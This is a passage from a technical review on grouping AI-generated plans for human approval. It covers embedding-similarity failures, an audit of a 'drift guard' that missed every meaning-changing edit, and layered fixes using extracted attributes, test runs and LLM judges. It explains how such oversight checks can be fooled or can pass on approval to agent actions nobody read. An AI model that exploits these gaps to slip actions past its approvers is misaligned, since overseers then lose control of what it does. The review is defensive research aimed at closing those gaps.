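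When only variants in the same column were compared, however, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. Reversals moved the vector further than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Vectors from most of these encoders reflect the decision to some extent, but differences in wording affect them much more. The same encoders distinguished high from low word overlap with an AUROC of at least 0.975, although that partly reflects how far apart Frias set the two levels. With smaller gaps in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

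The best encoders, bge and mxbai, did fairly well on the most relevant comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that both have an overlap of about 0.72. They scored 0.90 and 0.895 respectively for hypotheses, and 0.79 and 0.82 for constraints. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind. The 95 percent interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

Whether 0.90 is good enough depends on how common reversals are. Suppose reversals are as common as paraphrases, and the cosines of each follow a bell curve of the same width. A threshold that merges 80 percent of the paraphrases would also merge about 17 percent of the reversals, so roughly one merge in six would be false. With a stricter threshold that merges only half of the paraphrases, 6.5 percent of merges would still be false, which is above the 5 percent limit for someone who considers hiding a plan 19 times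 as bad as showing a repeat. With ten paraphrases for every reversal, the shares of false merges fall to about 2 percent and 0.7 percent. Frias constructed the pairs, so they don't show how often a model proposes plans that reverse one another.

### A deployed check that missed every harmful edit

The product that Frias audited has a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It flags the rewrite if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. Frias ran it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them.

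The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so it passed everything. Part of the failure is a badly placed threshold, since the harmful edits all scored at least 0.832, well above 0.60. But moving the threshold would hardly have helped. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of harmful edits that the guard flags and the share of faithful rewrites that it passes. A guard that passes everything scores 0.5. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, scored only 0.573 on the first set of edits and 0.550 on the second, which a separate authoring session had produced without access to Frias's texts or code.

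The results differ by type of edit. The AUROC in this table is the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a harmful edit.

| Type of edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Results for negation, which is usually blamed, were close to chance. Results for changes of obligation and quantity were far worse, and these changes are easy to overlook in a plan. If "must" becomes "should" in "The operator must verify the backup before deletion", the check becomes optional, and someone short of time may skip it. The first set had only five faithful rewrites and the second had ten, so the exact values mean little. But the order of the four types is more believable because it is nearly the same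 in both sets.

### The thresholds that software ships with

According to Frias's audit, default thresholds also vary in other software. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a filter for redundant documents that uses a cosine threshold of 0.95, while LlamaIndex, a similar library, accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. A keyword search found 36 places where software might use such a check, and Frias read 11 of them. Nine were real cosine checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95, including one that merges records automatically at 0.95.

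On the two-by-two texts, Frias tried five thresholds from this range (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with all nine encoder configurations and both tasks. Across the 90 combinations, balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. LangChain's filter does much the same job as a program that removes duplicate plans. At its default setting, it dropped the document that disagreed with the original 20 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the encoder and task.

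A better fixed threshold would not solve this, because the best threshold for pairs with many shared words differed from the best one for pairs with few by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26). Caches for model answers have the same problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes earlier work on the vCache system, in which the similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily and the best threshold varied widely between stored prompts.

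These checks' developers could easily have missed the failure. Frias read the test suites of four components and found no test with two texts that share wording but differ in the decision.

### Repairs that failed on new text

One repair Frias tried was to replace the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the matched comparison. On the two sets of edits for the drift guard, mxbai scored 0.485 and 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. An encoder that does well when word overlap is equal can still fail when harmful edits share more words with the original than faithful rewrites do.

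A more promising repair gave the check both the cosine and the lexical overlap, so that it could correct for shared wording. Frias set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance and predicted that the repair would reach it. It scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, so a team that tested it only on its own texts could have released it without seeing the failure. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while the harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so low overlap helped identify faithful rewrites. In the second set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps from 0.06 to 0.79, and low overlap no longer helped identify them.

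An entailment model did no better, with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. The 95 percent interval for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be useless or moderately useful on such edits. Entailment checks worked well on short factual answers, but they may not work as well here.

One product that Frias examined mapped its normalized vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can represent hierarchies well when an encoder trains in it. Applying the mapping after training does not change how pairs rank by distance. All the vectors have length 1, so they land at the same distance from the center, and the hyperbolic distance between any two increases with the ordinary distance. Adjusting cosines to match human ratings preserves the order of pairs in the same way.

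The audit is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design. One annotator labeled the pairs, and Frias tested only one deployed system end to end. One language model under one operator generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions. Language models also did the adversarial review of the main claims, and no independent person has repeated the work yet. The results are good evidence that a cosine check can fail badly, but they give only a weak indication of how often this happens.

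Sampled plans may also be easier to group correctly than Frias's edits. A model that writes two plans separately will usually word them differently even where they agree, so the riskier plan won't always have the higher overlap. The results at matched overlap may therefore be a better guide than the 0 of 56 result. Plans that differ in a single clause are still the most dangerous case.

### Negation in other tests

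Other researchers have found similar errors with other encoders. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that Azizi used to group answers, to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real." At Azizi's threshold of 0.7, all three sentences could end up in one group. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose encoders fail to score a paraphrase of a headline about obesity research well above its negation.

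The vectors do seem to contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that place text and images in the same space, and found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across different concepts. If both vectors have length 1, a shift of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of 0.95, and cosine treats a shift in the direction of "not" like a shift in any other direction. This agrees with Frias's finding that encoders register a reversal but the score depends mostly on wording.

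Plans with different risks are probably harder to separate when they are long. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with sentences that had only harmless changes. Some encoders separated the two kinds almost completely and others hardly at all, and the separation weakened as sentences grew longer. In a plan of several hundred words, a single "not" would affect the embedding even less.

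Retraining the encoder can help it handle negation, but can also make it worse at clustering. Truong and colleagues generated negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences and trained the encoder to place each original near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. The cosine for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the cosine for the true restatement rose to 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2, while the average on 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. Among these datasets, the score fell more on clustering, the task closest to grouping outputs, from 43.7 to 36.9.

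Frias mentions building on this kind of training, but it may not help with obligations. It pulls "I will probably go to school" toward "I will go to school" because the hedged sentence is closer to it in meaning than the negated one is. It could likewise pull "should verify the backup" toward "must verify the backup", and the drift guard did worst on this type of edit.

### Numbers, attributes and word order

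Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether embeddings preserve numbers. They wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number, such as a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. An encoder passes if it embeds the question closer to the correct answer. Thirteen encoders were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Encoders based on large language models averaged 56 percent, and smaller encoders averaged 51. Results also depended on the number format. The best score was 74 percent, on decimals such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance.

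This test is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the encoder also has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. The results suggest that an encoder's distances carry little usable information about amounts. But the test doesn't measure how close the two answers are to each other, so we can't use it to estimate how often a program would merge them. Deng, Duan and colleagues give the example of two patients' notes, one with a blood pressure of 120/80 and the other with 180/110. The texts are almost identical, but the second patient may be in danger. Similarly, a plan that keeps a backup for 3 days and one that keeps it for 30 can have almost the same wording but different risks.

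Some encoders detect a changed name more reliably than a changed attribute or relation. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on sets of three texts, made up of an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but has a different meaning. An encoder succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two large recent encoders succeeded almost every time when the distractor swapped a named entity, such as a person or place. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as size, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. A program that groups plans with such an encoder might therefore separate plans that delete data in Paris and in Oslo, yet merge a plan that checks the copy before deleting the original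 with one that checks it afterwards.

In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) isolated the effect of word order by using sentence pairs in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases share equally many words. An example of such a non-paraphrase would be "Move the data from the old server to the new one" and "Move the data from the new server to the old one." Nineteen encoders reached an AUROC of at most 0.70 on 900 English pairs, and most of the commonly used ones scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Deng then gave both sentences to a language model together and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. The classifier reached 0.90 to 0.96 with most of the newer models, but fell to about chance when Deng replaced the second sentence of each pair with an unrelated one.

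The result supports checking two plans together instead of encoding them separately, but not every joint check works. Three BGE models that score pairs of texts reached 0.89 to 0.94, while other pair-scoring models, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, reached only 0.55 to 0.64. Asking a language model for a yes-or-no verdict gave 0.92 to 0.99 for Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but only about 0.61 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to compare plans should test it on pairs that share most of their words.

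Deng also simulated a question-answering system with 2,222 stored entries. When the correct entry had a stored near-copy with some words swapped, cosine returned the correct entry 47 percent of the time. Adding a joint check raised this to about 90 percent. For 300 queries, only the near-copy was stored, so the system should have returned nothing. It returned an entry for 99 percent of them with cosine alone and for about half with the joint check added. On ordinary questions from Quora, where rewordings share many words, cosine alone was right 86 percent of the time. A method can therefore have high average accuracy on everyday text and still fail almost every time on pairs that differ in one important respect. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Deng has not yet released the code.

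### The lack of a direct test on risk

All these experiments test whether changing a text's meaning moves its embedding vector, but a change in meaning can be trivial or dangerous. A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no study comparing the distance between plans' embeddings with people's ratings of the plans' risk, reversibility or side effects.

The closest evidence somewhat favors embeddings. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the embeddings of many responses to the same safety-critical prompt. The unsafe responses mostly occupy different regions from the safe ones, though the overlap varies by prompt. But a response that helps with a harmful request probably differs from a refusal in most of its content, so the two are easier to separate than two plans for the same job that differ in one precaution.

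### What a small distance can guarantee

A limit on distance would be enough if plans with similar embeddings always had similar value. Suppose a plan's value to the person choosing runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between embeddings. If a representative is within distance *r* of every plan it replaces, showing it instead of the best of them loses at most *L* × *r* in value. For example, with *L* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1.

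The drug instructions give a lower bound on *L*. Their cosine similarity is 0.9608, so their normalized vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.9608) = 0.28 apart. Suppose that, for a participant with chest tightness, withholding the drug is worth 1 and administering it is worth 0. The value then changes by 1 over a distance of 0.28, so *L* is at least 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

Paraphrases with a cosine of 0.80 are 0.63 apart. To group them, *r* must be at least 0.63, which makes the bound on the loss 3.6 × 0.63, or about 2.3. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the loss below 0.05 would require a radius of 0.014, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9999. At that threshold, the program would merge little except verbatim copies. Even an *L* of 3.6 may be too low. The closest harmful edit in Frias's audit had a cosine of 0.9997, a distance of only 0.024. If that edit changed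 the value by 0.1, *L* would have to be above 4.

This is a bound on the worst case. A small distance between plans can't by itself rule out a large difference in value. Most plans near a representative may still be good substitutes for it, and labeling a sample can show how many are.

Computing a risk score from the same embeddings does not easily solve this problem. Suppose a program scores each plan by its cosine with a description of harm. If two normalized vectors are a distance ε apart, their cosines with the vector of any third text differ by at most ε. This follows from an inequality that *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) uses to analyze attacks on caches. The risk scores of the two drug instructions could therefore differ by no more than 0.28. A trained classifier can give some directions more weight, so its score can change more over a small distance, but the vectors must contain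 the information in a form it can use. When Deng trained a linear classifier on the vectors of a small BGE encoder, the AUROC for word order rose only from 0.588 to 0.607.

If a group contains only plans with similar consequences, the difference between their values can be usefully bounded. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound in *ARIA*, for a method that averages the rewards of similar actions to train agents for games such as negotiation. If any two actions in a group have immediate rewards within ε of each other, and the probabilities of what happens next also differ by at most ε, then their long-run values differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2.

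ARIA forms its groups from sentence embeddings, which don't guarantee that this condition holds. Standard measures of cluster quality, including the silhouette score, were best with two groups for the negotiation actions, too few to preserve distinctions that mattered in the game. Yang and colleagues therefore chose the number of groups in another way, and ARIA improved performance by an average of 9.95 percent across four games. Training can tolerate some false merges because it averages over many actions, but a manager who approves one plan has no averaging to limit the effect of a false merge.

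### Hidden alternatives and approvals that reach too far

Suppose a model produces twelve plans for moving a database, two of which keep a backup, and a program puts all twelve in one group. If the program shows one member chosen at random, it leaves out both backup plans 83 percent of the time. If it shows three, it still leaves out both 55 percent of the time. Showing the medoid could be worse than showing a random member, because the medoid tends to be near the bulk of the group, and ten of these twelve plans have no backup.

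The manager might then approve a plan they would have rejected if they had also seen the safer one. The rarer a precaution is among the model's outputs, the more likely a false merge is to hide it.

A false merge can also extend an approval to plans that nobody has read. Suppose the screen shows one of the two backup plans and the manager approves it. If the software treats the whole group as approved and carries out a random member, it will run a plan without a backup 83 percent of the time. Software could make the same mistake by storing approved plans and letting an agent carry out any later plan that is close enough to one of them. At a threshold of 0.95, an agent with permission to withhold the study drug would also be allowed to administer it.

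A better encoder would make fewer such errors, but this use of approvals would still be unsound. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that the harm in an agent's action depends on how the authority it exercises relates to the authority the user granted, which can't be determined from the text alone. "Delete the old logs" is harmless if the user owns the logs and has finished with them, but it may be a serious breach if they belong to another department. The two plans would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 because their wording is identical.

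If grouping hides a safer plan, the manager loses a better option but has at least read the plan that goes ahead. When one approval covers a whole group, the software can take an action the manager never saw. This second problem is easier to prevent, because the software can store the exact text and circumstances of each approved plan and request approval again if either changes.

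## How can plans be grouped by their consequences instead of their wording?

A program that groups plans by their consequences needs information that a general-purpose embedding reflects only weakly, such as whether a plan permanently destroys anything. It can get this information by telling the encoder which aspect of a plan matters, having a language model extract stated attributes, running the plans, or predicting what they would do. Each approach has a different weakness, which is a reason to use several together.

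### Telling the encoder what to compare

Two plans can be alike in one respect and different in another, and a single cosine mixes the two. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, describe overall similarity as a weighted average,

similarity = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the similarity in aspect *i* and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. In the file-server example, P1 archives the old logs before deleting them, and P3 deletes them without archiving. Both have the same purpose, act on the same server, select the same files and delete them. If those four aspects and the existence of a copy have equal weight, P1 and P3 score 0.8, although they score 0 on whether a copy exists.

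Conditional similarity rates two texts on one named aspect, called the condition. For example, people gave a sentence about a windsurfer and a sentence about a surfer 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", since both stand on a board, but 1 for "the way the object is propelled". Deshpande and colleagues collected 18,908 such ratings and found that models of the time did poorly. The encoder SimCSE had a Spearman correlation of 47.5 with the human ratings, compared with 88.09 on ordinary similarity, where 100 means the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do. Some of the difficulty came from the ratings themselves. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the validation set in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* and found discrepancies in 55 percent of the examples.

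An encoder can also take an instruction along with the text. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder called INSTRUCTOR on 330 tasks, each with a written instruction. It beat the previous best model by an average of 3.4 percent on 70 test tasks, 66 of which it had not been trained on. For plans, the instruction might be "Represent this plan by whether its effects can be undone".

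More recent results suggest that the instruction alone has little effect. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong general encoder, on a corrected version of the conditional ratings. It scored only 24.59. Adding a small network trained on human ratings raised the score to 71.64, and retraining the encoder itself raised it to 79.91. The small network took less than a minute to train, so most of the effort in doing the same for plans would go into collecting the ratings.

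Even when a text is embedded with respect to a condition, its vector still contains much that is unrelated to that condition. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, had a language model compress a text into one word with respect to a condition and used the model's internal state as the embedding. On a set of tweets labeled by emotion, these embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.763 to embeddings made without the condition. They then computed a second embedding with the condition hidden and removed what the two had in common. This raised the score on conditional similarity only from 36.2 to 37.9, even though they tuned the method separately for each dataset.

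Training an encoder on the desired groups works much better, at least for products. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on pictures and descriptions of products. Two products belonged together only if they agreed on every attribute in the instruction, such as color and material. The researchers scored the groups by V-measure, which is 100 for a perfect grouping and falls when groups mix different products or split matching ones. On 449 tasks in 50 product categories that were absent from training, the trained encoder scored 95.01, compared with 53.06 for the best general-purpose encoder.

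Plans may be harder to group this way than product photographs, because a photograph shows the product's color, but a plan's text may not settle whether its effects are reversible. An encoder that follows instructions on one kind of data also may not follow them on another. When Xu and colleagues applied their encoders to a set of natural photographs, the groups improved, but changing the instruction had a weaker and less consistent effect. An encoder instructed to group plans by reversibility could therefore still group them partly by topic, and the groups would look just as tidy.

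### Extracting attributes and vetoing merges

Instead of a vector, a program can ask for specific facts. A language model reads each plan and answers the same short list of questions about it, and the program allows a merge only if all the answers match. A single difference is a veto. In terms of the weighted average, a veto replaces the average with the lowest similarity in any aspect, which takes P1 and P3 from 0.8 to 0. For the five plans, the answers might be:

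| Plans | What does it delete? | Who is affected? | Which permissions does it use? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | Old logs | People who use the logs | Delete files, write to archive | Yes |
| P3 | Old logs | People who use the logs | Delete files | No |
| P4, P5 | Nothing | Whoever pays for the disk | Buy equipment | Yes |

P3 now stays in a separate group from P1, however similar their wording. Matching on every answer is transitive, unlike closeness between embeddings, so the order of the plans doesn't affect the groups.

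This holds only if the program handles missing answers carefully. If "not stated" matches any answer, a vague plan can again link two plans that differ. It is safer to treat "not stated" as a separate answer that matches neither "yes" nor "no", and to ask the proposing model for the missing answer.

Free-text answers are also hard to compare, because "the archive" and "the archive server" may be the same place. One solution is to compare the answers by embedding, as Tu and colleagues did after turning each condition into a question for a language model. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala point out that errors can pass from one step of such a chain to the next. For plans, comparing by embedding also brings back the problem of grouping by wording, since "can be restored" and "cannot be restored" are nearly the same text. Using a fixed set of permitted answers for the most important questions avoids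 this problem.

Each extra question can prevent a false merge but also adds a chance of a false split. Suppose there are four yes-or-no questions, and the model answers each correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two equivalent plans then match on any one question 90.5 percent of the time and on all four 67 percent of the time, so the veto wrongly separates about a third of the true duplicates. Two plans that differ on one of the four questions mistakenly match on all four only about 7 percent of the time. With ten questions, the veto separates 63 percent of the true duplicates. The form should therefore be short and contain only questions that could change someone's decision.

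EVALET (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well language models extract such information. The system helps people examine many model outputs under criteria they write themselves. For each criterion, a language model finds the relevant fragments of an output, describes each fragment's function and rates it as positive or negative. EVALET then embeds these descriptions instead of the original wording, so it can group fragments that share almost no words. For example, explanations of the immune system for a child included cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" and cells that "move like giant armored tanks". EVALET groups both as war imagery under the criterion of age appropriateness.

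Embedding a description still produces some wrong groups, so a language model reassigns the small clusters to larger themes at the end. The model doesn't recheck the fragments within each small cluster, so a false merge there can remain.

In passages where people had marked errors, the extraction found 90.2 percent of the marked sentences, and 60.7 percent of the sentences it selected were marked. Missing a tenth of the relevant sentences is acceptable for an overview of a model's habits, but it is more serious when a missed sentence would have prevented a merge. Kim and colleagues also report that the method misjudged context and importance. It flagged parts of an answer about popping a balloon as harmful, and it gave a serious problem no more weight than a minor one.

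### Running the outputs and comparing the results

If the outputs are programs, running them can reveal differences in effect that are hard to find in the text. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, grouped programs in this way. As *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes, the system generated up to a million programs for a problem and could submit ten. It selected them as follows:

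1. Run every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discard those that fail, which removed more than 99 percent.
2. Run the remaining programs on new inputs that a model had generated.
3. Group the programs by their behavior on those inputs, and choose the submissions from the groups.

The system doesn't need the correct outputs for the new inputs, because it only compares the programs' outputs with each other. Programs with quite different code can end up in the same group, and changing one character can move a program to another group.

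With 100,000 samples, grouping raised the share of test problems that the largest model solved from 27.7 to 29.6 percent. For a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, grouping raised the share from 24.2 to 28.4 percent with a million samples but didn't help with 1,000. This is probably because, on average, only about six of the 1,000 samples would pass the example tests, so the system could submit them all. Even with grouping, the results were well below what a perfect selector would have achieved.

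The size of a behavioral group can also indicate when to return no answer. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method that returns a program only if a large enough share of the samples behave identically on generated tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this reduced the error rate among returned programs from about 65 percent to under 2 percent, but left some problems unanswered. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the request. Samples based on the same misreading behave the same way, so they look reliable when run.

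Systems that repair software by proposing patches (small changes to existing code) have often grouped them by text or structure. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes one system that groups patches with equivalent syntax trees and another that applies *k*-means to embeddings. A selector in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) groups patches whose code is identical after normalization. Such methods can separate patches that have the same effect. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that 43 to 68 percent of repair agents' successful patches were not clones of the developer's fix, even when the comparison allowed for small differences in code.

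*TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) searches for tests that make candidate patches behave differently. It collects patches from four agents and runs the software's tests on all of them. If no test separates the patches, a language model repeatedly adds, changes or removes tests, using a summary of earlier failed edits. The search stops when at least one test passes for some patches and fails for others, and a separate checker then uses the result to choose a patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, TestGRAD solved 84.2 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the best alternative method.

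The search stops after finding one test that separates the patches, so patches that differ in other ways can still look the same. This may be enough to pick a single patch but not to group all of them. The reported success rate has a similar limitation because, as He and colleagues note, patches can pass the benchmark's tests and still behave differently from the developers' fix.

Two programs or plans can give the same results on every test and still differ in conditions the tests don't include. If two programs differ on 1 percent of inputs, a test of fifty random inputs will miss the difference about 60 percent of the time. This matters for plans because precautions often affect the outcome only in rare conditions. A plan that checks the archive copy and a plan that doesn't will leave the same files behind unless the copy fails.

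A program could run the file-server plans safely by restoring a snapshot of the server on an isolated machine. It would carry out P1, P2 and P3 in turn and compare the files, the archive and the free space, ignoring differences such as timestamps. P1 and P2 would leave the same state, but P3 would leave no archive. A program can't test P4 and P5 this way because they involve buying a disk, and it can't test a press release or a hiring decision either. A simulation may be possible, but its results depend on what the designer included.

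Running a plan can also be dangerous. A restored snapshot may contain working passwords, so a script could email real customers or delete files on a shared drive. Removing the passwords and the network connection prevents this but changes what the test measures. If P1's archive is on another machine, P1 will now fail, and the program may wrongly separate it from a paraphrase that handles the missing connection differently.

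### Predicting consequences without running anything

Where execution is impossible or too risky, a model can predict the result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Router*, do this for commands on network equipment. One language model proposes five actions for a request, and a smaller one predicts how the device would respond to each. The system converts each prediction into a score for progress, *r*, and a score for risk, *ρ*, where risk means irreversible or highly disruptive change. It runs the action with the highest value of

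*r* − λ*ρ*

where λ sets how much risk counts. For example, suppose that one connection to a neighboring network needs a reset. The command "clear bgp \*" resets every such connection, so it may complete the task but should receive a high risk score.

The progress and risk scores should remain visible after they are combined. With λ = 1, an action with progress 0.9 and risk 0.5 has the same total as one with progress 0.5 and risk 0.1, but a manager might permit only the second. Agentic Router uses the scores only to rank actions, but they could also help group them.

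Suppose a program groups two plans only if their predicted progress differs by at most *a* and their predicted risk by at most *b*. Their total scores, with risk weighted by λ, then differ by at most *a* + λ*b*, which is 0.1 if *a* and *b* are 0.05 and λ is 1. If each prediction can be wrong by up to *e*, the true totals can differ by a further 2*e*(1 + λ). An *e* of 0.1 raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.5, so most of the possible difference comes from prediction error. Two plans with equal scores can also cause different harms, such as losing the logs or taking the server offline for a day. It is therefore better to group plans by their predicted consequences and keep the scores for ranking.

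There is evidence that Agentic Router chooses actions that work, but little evidence that it chooses safe ones. Across 140 requests, the full system's first choice worked more often than those of the alternatives, including voting among five samples. Chen and colleagues trained the scoring on 300 records with hand-labeled risk, but did not report how accurate the risk scores were or how often the system caused disruption. If the first action fails, the system may also run lower-ranked ones to collect more feedback. These could include an action ranked low because of its risk, unless an operator adds a firm limit.

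### A layered procedure for the five plans

A single procedure could combine these parts by using embeddings to find candidate merges, attributes to reject some of them, and an LLM judge to decide the rest. None of the studies above tests this proposal as a whole, but *InfCode-C++* (2025) is a partial precedent. This repair system first removes patches with no distinct effect on behavior, then tests the others and has language models vote on those that remain.

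1. Write a short form with questions about what a plan deletes, who is affected, which permissions it uses and whether it can be undone. Have a language model complete it for every plan and quote the passage that supports each answer.
2. Embed the plans and propose every pair above a low cosine cutoff, here 0.78.
3. Veto each proposed pair whose answers differ. If safe test runs or predictions are available, veto pairs whose results differ as well.
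4. Give the judge the original request and the full text of both plans for each remaining pair. Ask it to list the differences before it decides whether any of them could change someone's choice.
5. Form groups in which the judge has approved every pair.

| Pair | Cosine | Attributes | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P3 | 0.92 | Differ | Not asked | Separate |
| P4 and P5 | 0.82 | Match | Equivalent | Merged |
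| P1 and P2 | 0.80 | Match | Equivalent | Merged |
| P2 and P3 | 0.74 | Not compared | Not asked | Separate |

The six other pairs have cosines of 0.50 or less, so the groups are {P1, P2}, {P3} and {P4, P5}, as the careful reader wanted. P1 and P3 are no longer merged just because they have the highest cosine. Filling in the form takes one call per plan, and the judge examines only two of the ten pairs.

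A pair has to pass every check, so the order of the checks affects only how much computation is needed. Requiring every check also makes false merges rarer and false splits more common. Suppose all dangerous variants pass the embedding check, 7 percent of them pass the attribute check, and the judge wrongly approves 10 percent of the pairs it receives. If the last two errors are independent, 0.7 percent of the dangerous variants are merged. If true duplicates pass the three checks 95, 67 and 90 percent of the time, only 57 percent of them would merge, and the person choosing a plan would see many repeats.

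The veto causes most of those repeats. When only one answer differs, the program could have the extracting model reread both plans side by side and compare the quoted passages, then lift the veto if the first answer was clearly a mistake. This would recover some duplicates, but it could also lift the veto wrongly if the model misses a real difference when rereading.

### Missing attributes, omitted side effects and shared errors

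Comparing answers on the form can't separate plans that differ only in ways its questions don't cover. Suppose a sixth plan copies the old logs to an archive that outside contractors can read, then deletes the originals. Its answers could match P1's on all four questions, even though it exposes private data. The judge sees the full text and might notice the difference, especially if it is told to look for differences that the form doesn't cover.

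It also helps to look for missing questions before writing the form. In the *EVALET* study, some of the ten participants said the system showed them kinds of content they had not considered. A similar open-ended reading of a sample of plans could suggest new questions. The program could also adapt TestGRAD's search by having a model look for a situation where two apparently equivalent plans would lead to different results. For example, asking what happens if the archive is full might separate a plan that stops from one that deletes the logs anyway.

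Some of a plan's consequences don't appear in its text. Suppose a billing program reads the old logs every month, and neither P1 nor P2 mentions it. A model that extracts only what the plans state will not report the effect on billing. If both plans break the billing program, grouping them is still correct, but the person who approves either one doesn't learn about the damage. If P1 deletes the logs before the monthly bill and P2 deletes them after it, grouping them is a false merge. To detect the effect on billing, the extracting model or predictor needs facts about the server, such as a list of the programs that read each folder. A test run would show the problem only if the copy included the billing program and ran long enough to produce a bill.

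The extracting model may also repeat the proposing model's mistakes. Suppose the proposing model assumes that the archive folder is on a separate disk, when it is on the full disk. P1 then frees no space, and a disk failure would destroy the only copy of the logs. If the same model completes the form, it will probably make the same assumption and record that the deletion can be undone. A judge based on that model may agree, so the three steps provide little more protection than one. In the earlier calculation, if the judge approves every dangerous pair that the attributes miss, the share of false merges rises from 0.7 to 7 percent.

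Using a different model for extraction should help, although models from different developers can share errors too. Checking the system directly is better where possible. A single read-only command can show which disk holds the archive folder, and its output doesn't depend on any model's assumptions.

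## How should grouped outputs be shown to the person who decides?

A person who sees only one plan from each group can't notice when the program has merged two plans by mistake. Showing every plan avoids this but requires the person to read the whole pool. Some interfaces are designed to avoid both problems by keeping all the text on screen and making repetition quick to skip. Researchers have tested several of these with users, mostly on short texts such as emails and advice.

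### Reading many responses at once

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, began by interviewing eight people who build or evaluate systems based on language models. All eight read outputs by hand, because automatic scores didn't predict what would work for their purpose. One company founder printed a thousand outputs and read them all. Gero and colleagues then built five displays for tens to hundreds of responses:

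- The *plain grid* arranges responses in rows and columns, for instance with one column per model.
- *Exact matches* highlights long phrases that several responses share.
- *Unique words* highlights the five words in each response that best distinguish it from the others.
- *Grid PDC* gives matching sentences in different responses the same color.
- *Interleaved PDC* takes the responses apart and lists matching sentences under one another, with repeated words in gray.

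PDC stands for Positional Diction Clustering, an algorithm that matches sentences by their words and by their place in the response. It measures the word overlap of two sentences by counting the words in each that also occur in the other, then dividing by their combined length. "Copy the old logs to the archive" and "Copy the old logs to the backup disk" have six such words each and fifteen words in total, so they score 12/15, or 0.8. The algorithm works as follows:

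1. Split every response into sentences and put each sentence in its own group.
2. Take the pairs of sentences in order, starting with the highest word overlap.
3. Merge the two sentences' groups if 1.5 times the overlap plus the similarity in position exceeds 1.2, and if at least 70 percent of the sentences in the merged group would come from different responses.
4. List the groups in the order in which their sentences typically appear.

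This formula gives position a lot of weight. If two sentences in the same place have a position similarity of 1, an overlap of 0.14 is enough to group them, and two seven-word sentences reach that by sharing one word. This may be why some groups grew so large that users couldn't tell what the sentences had in common.

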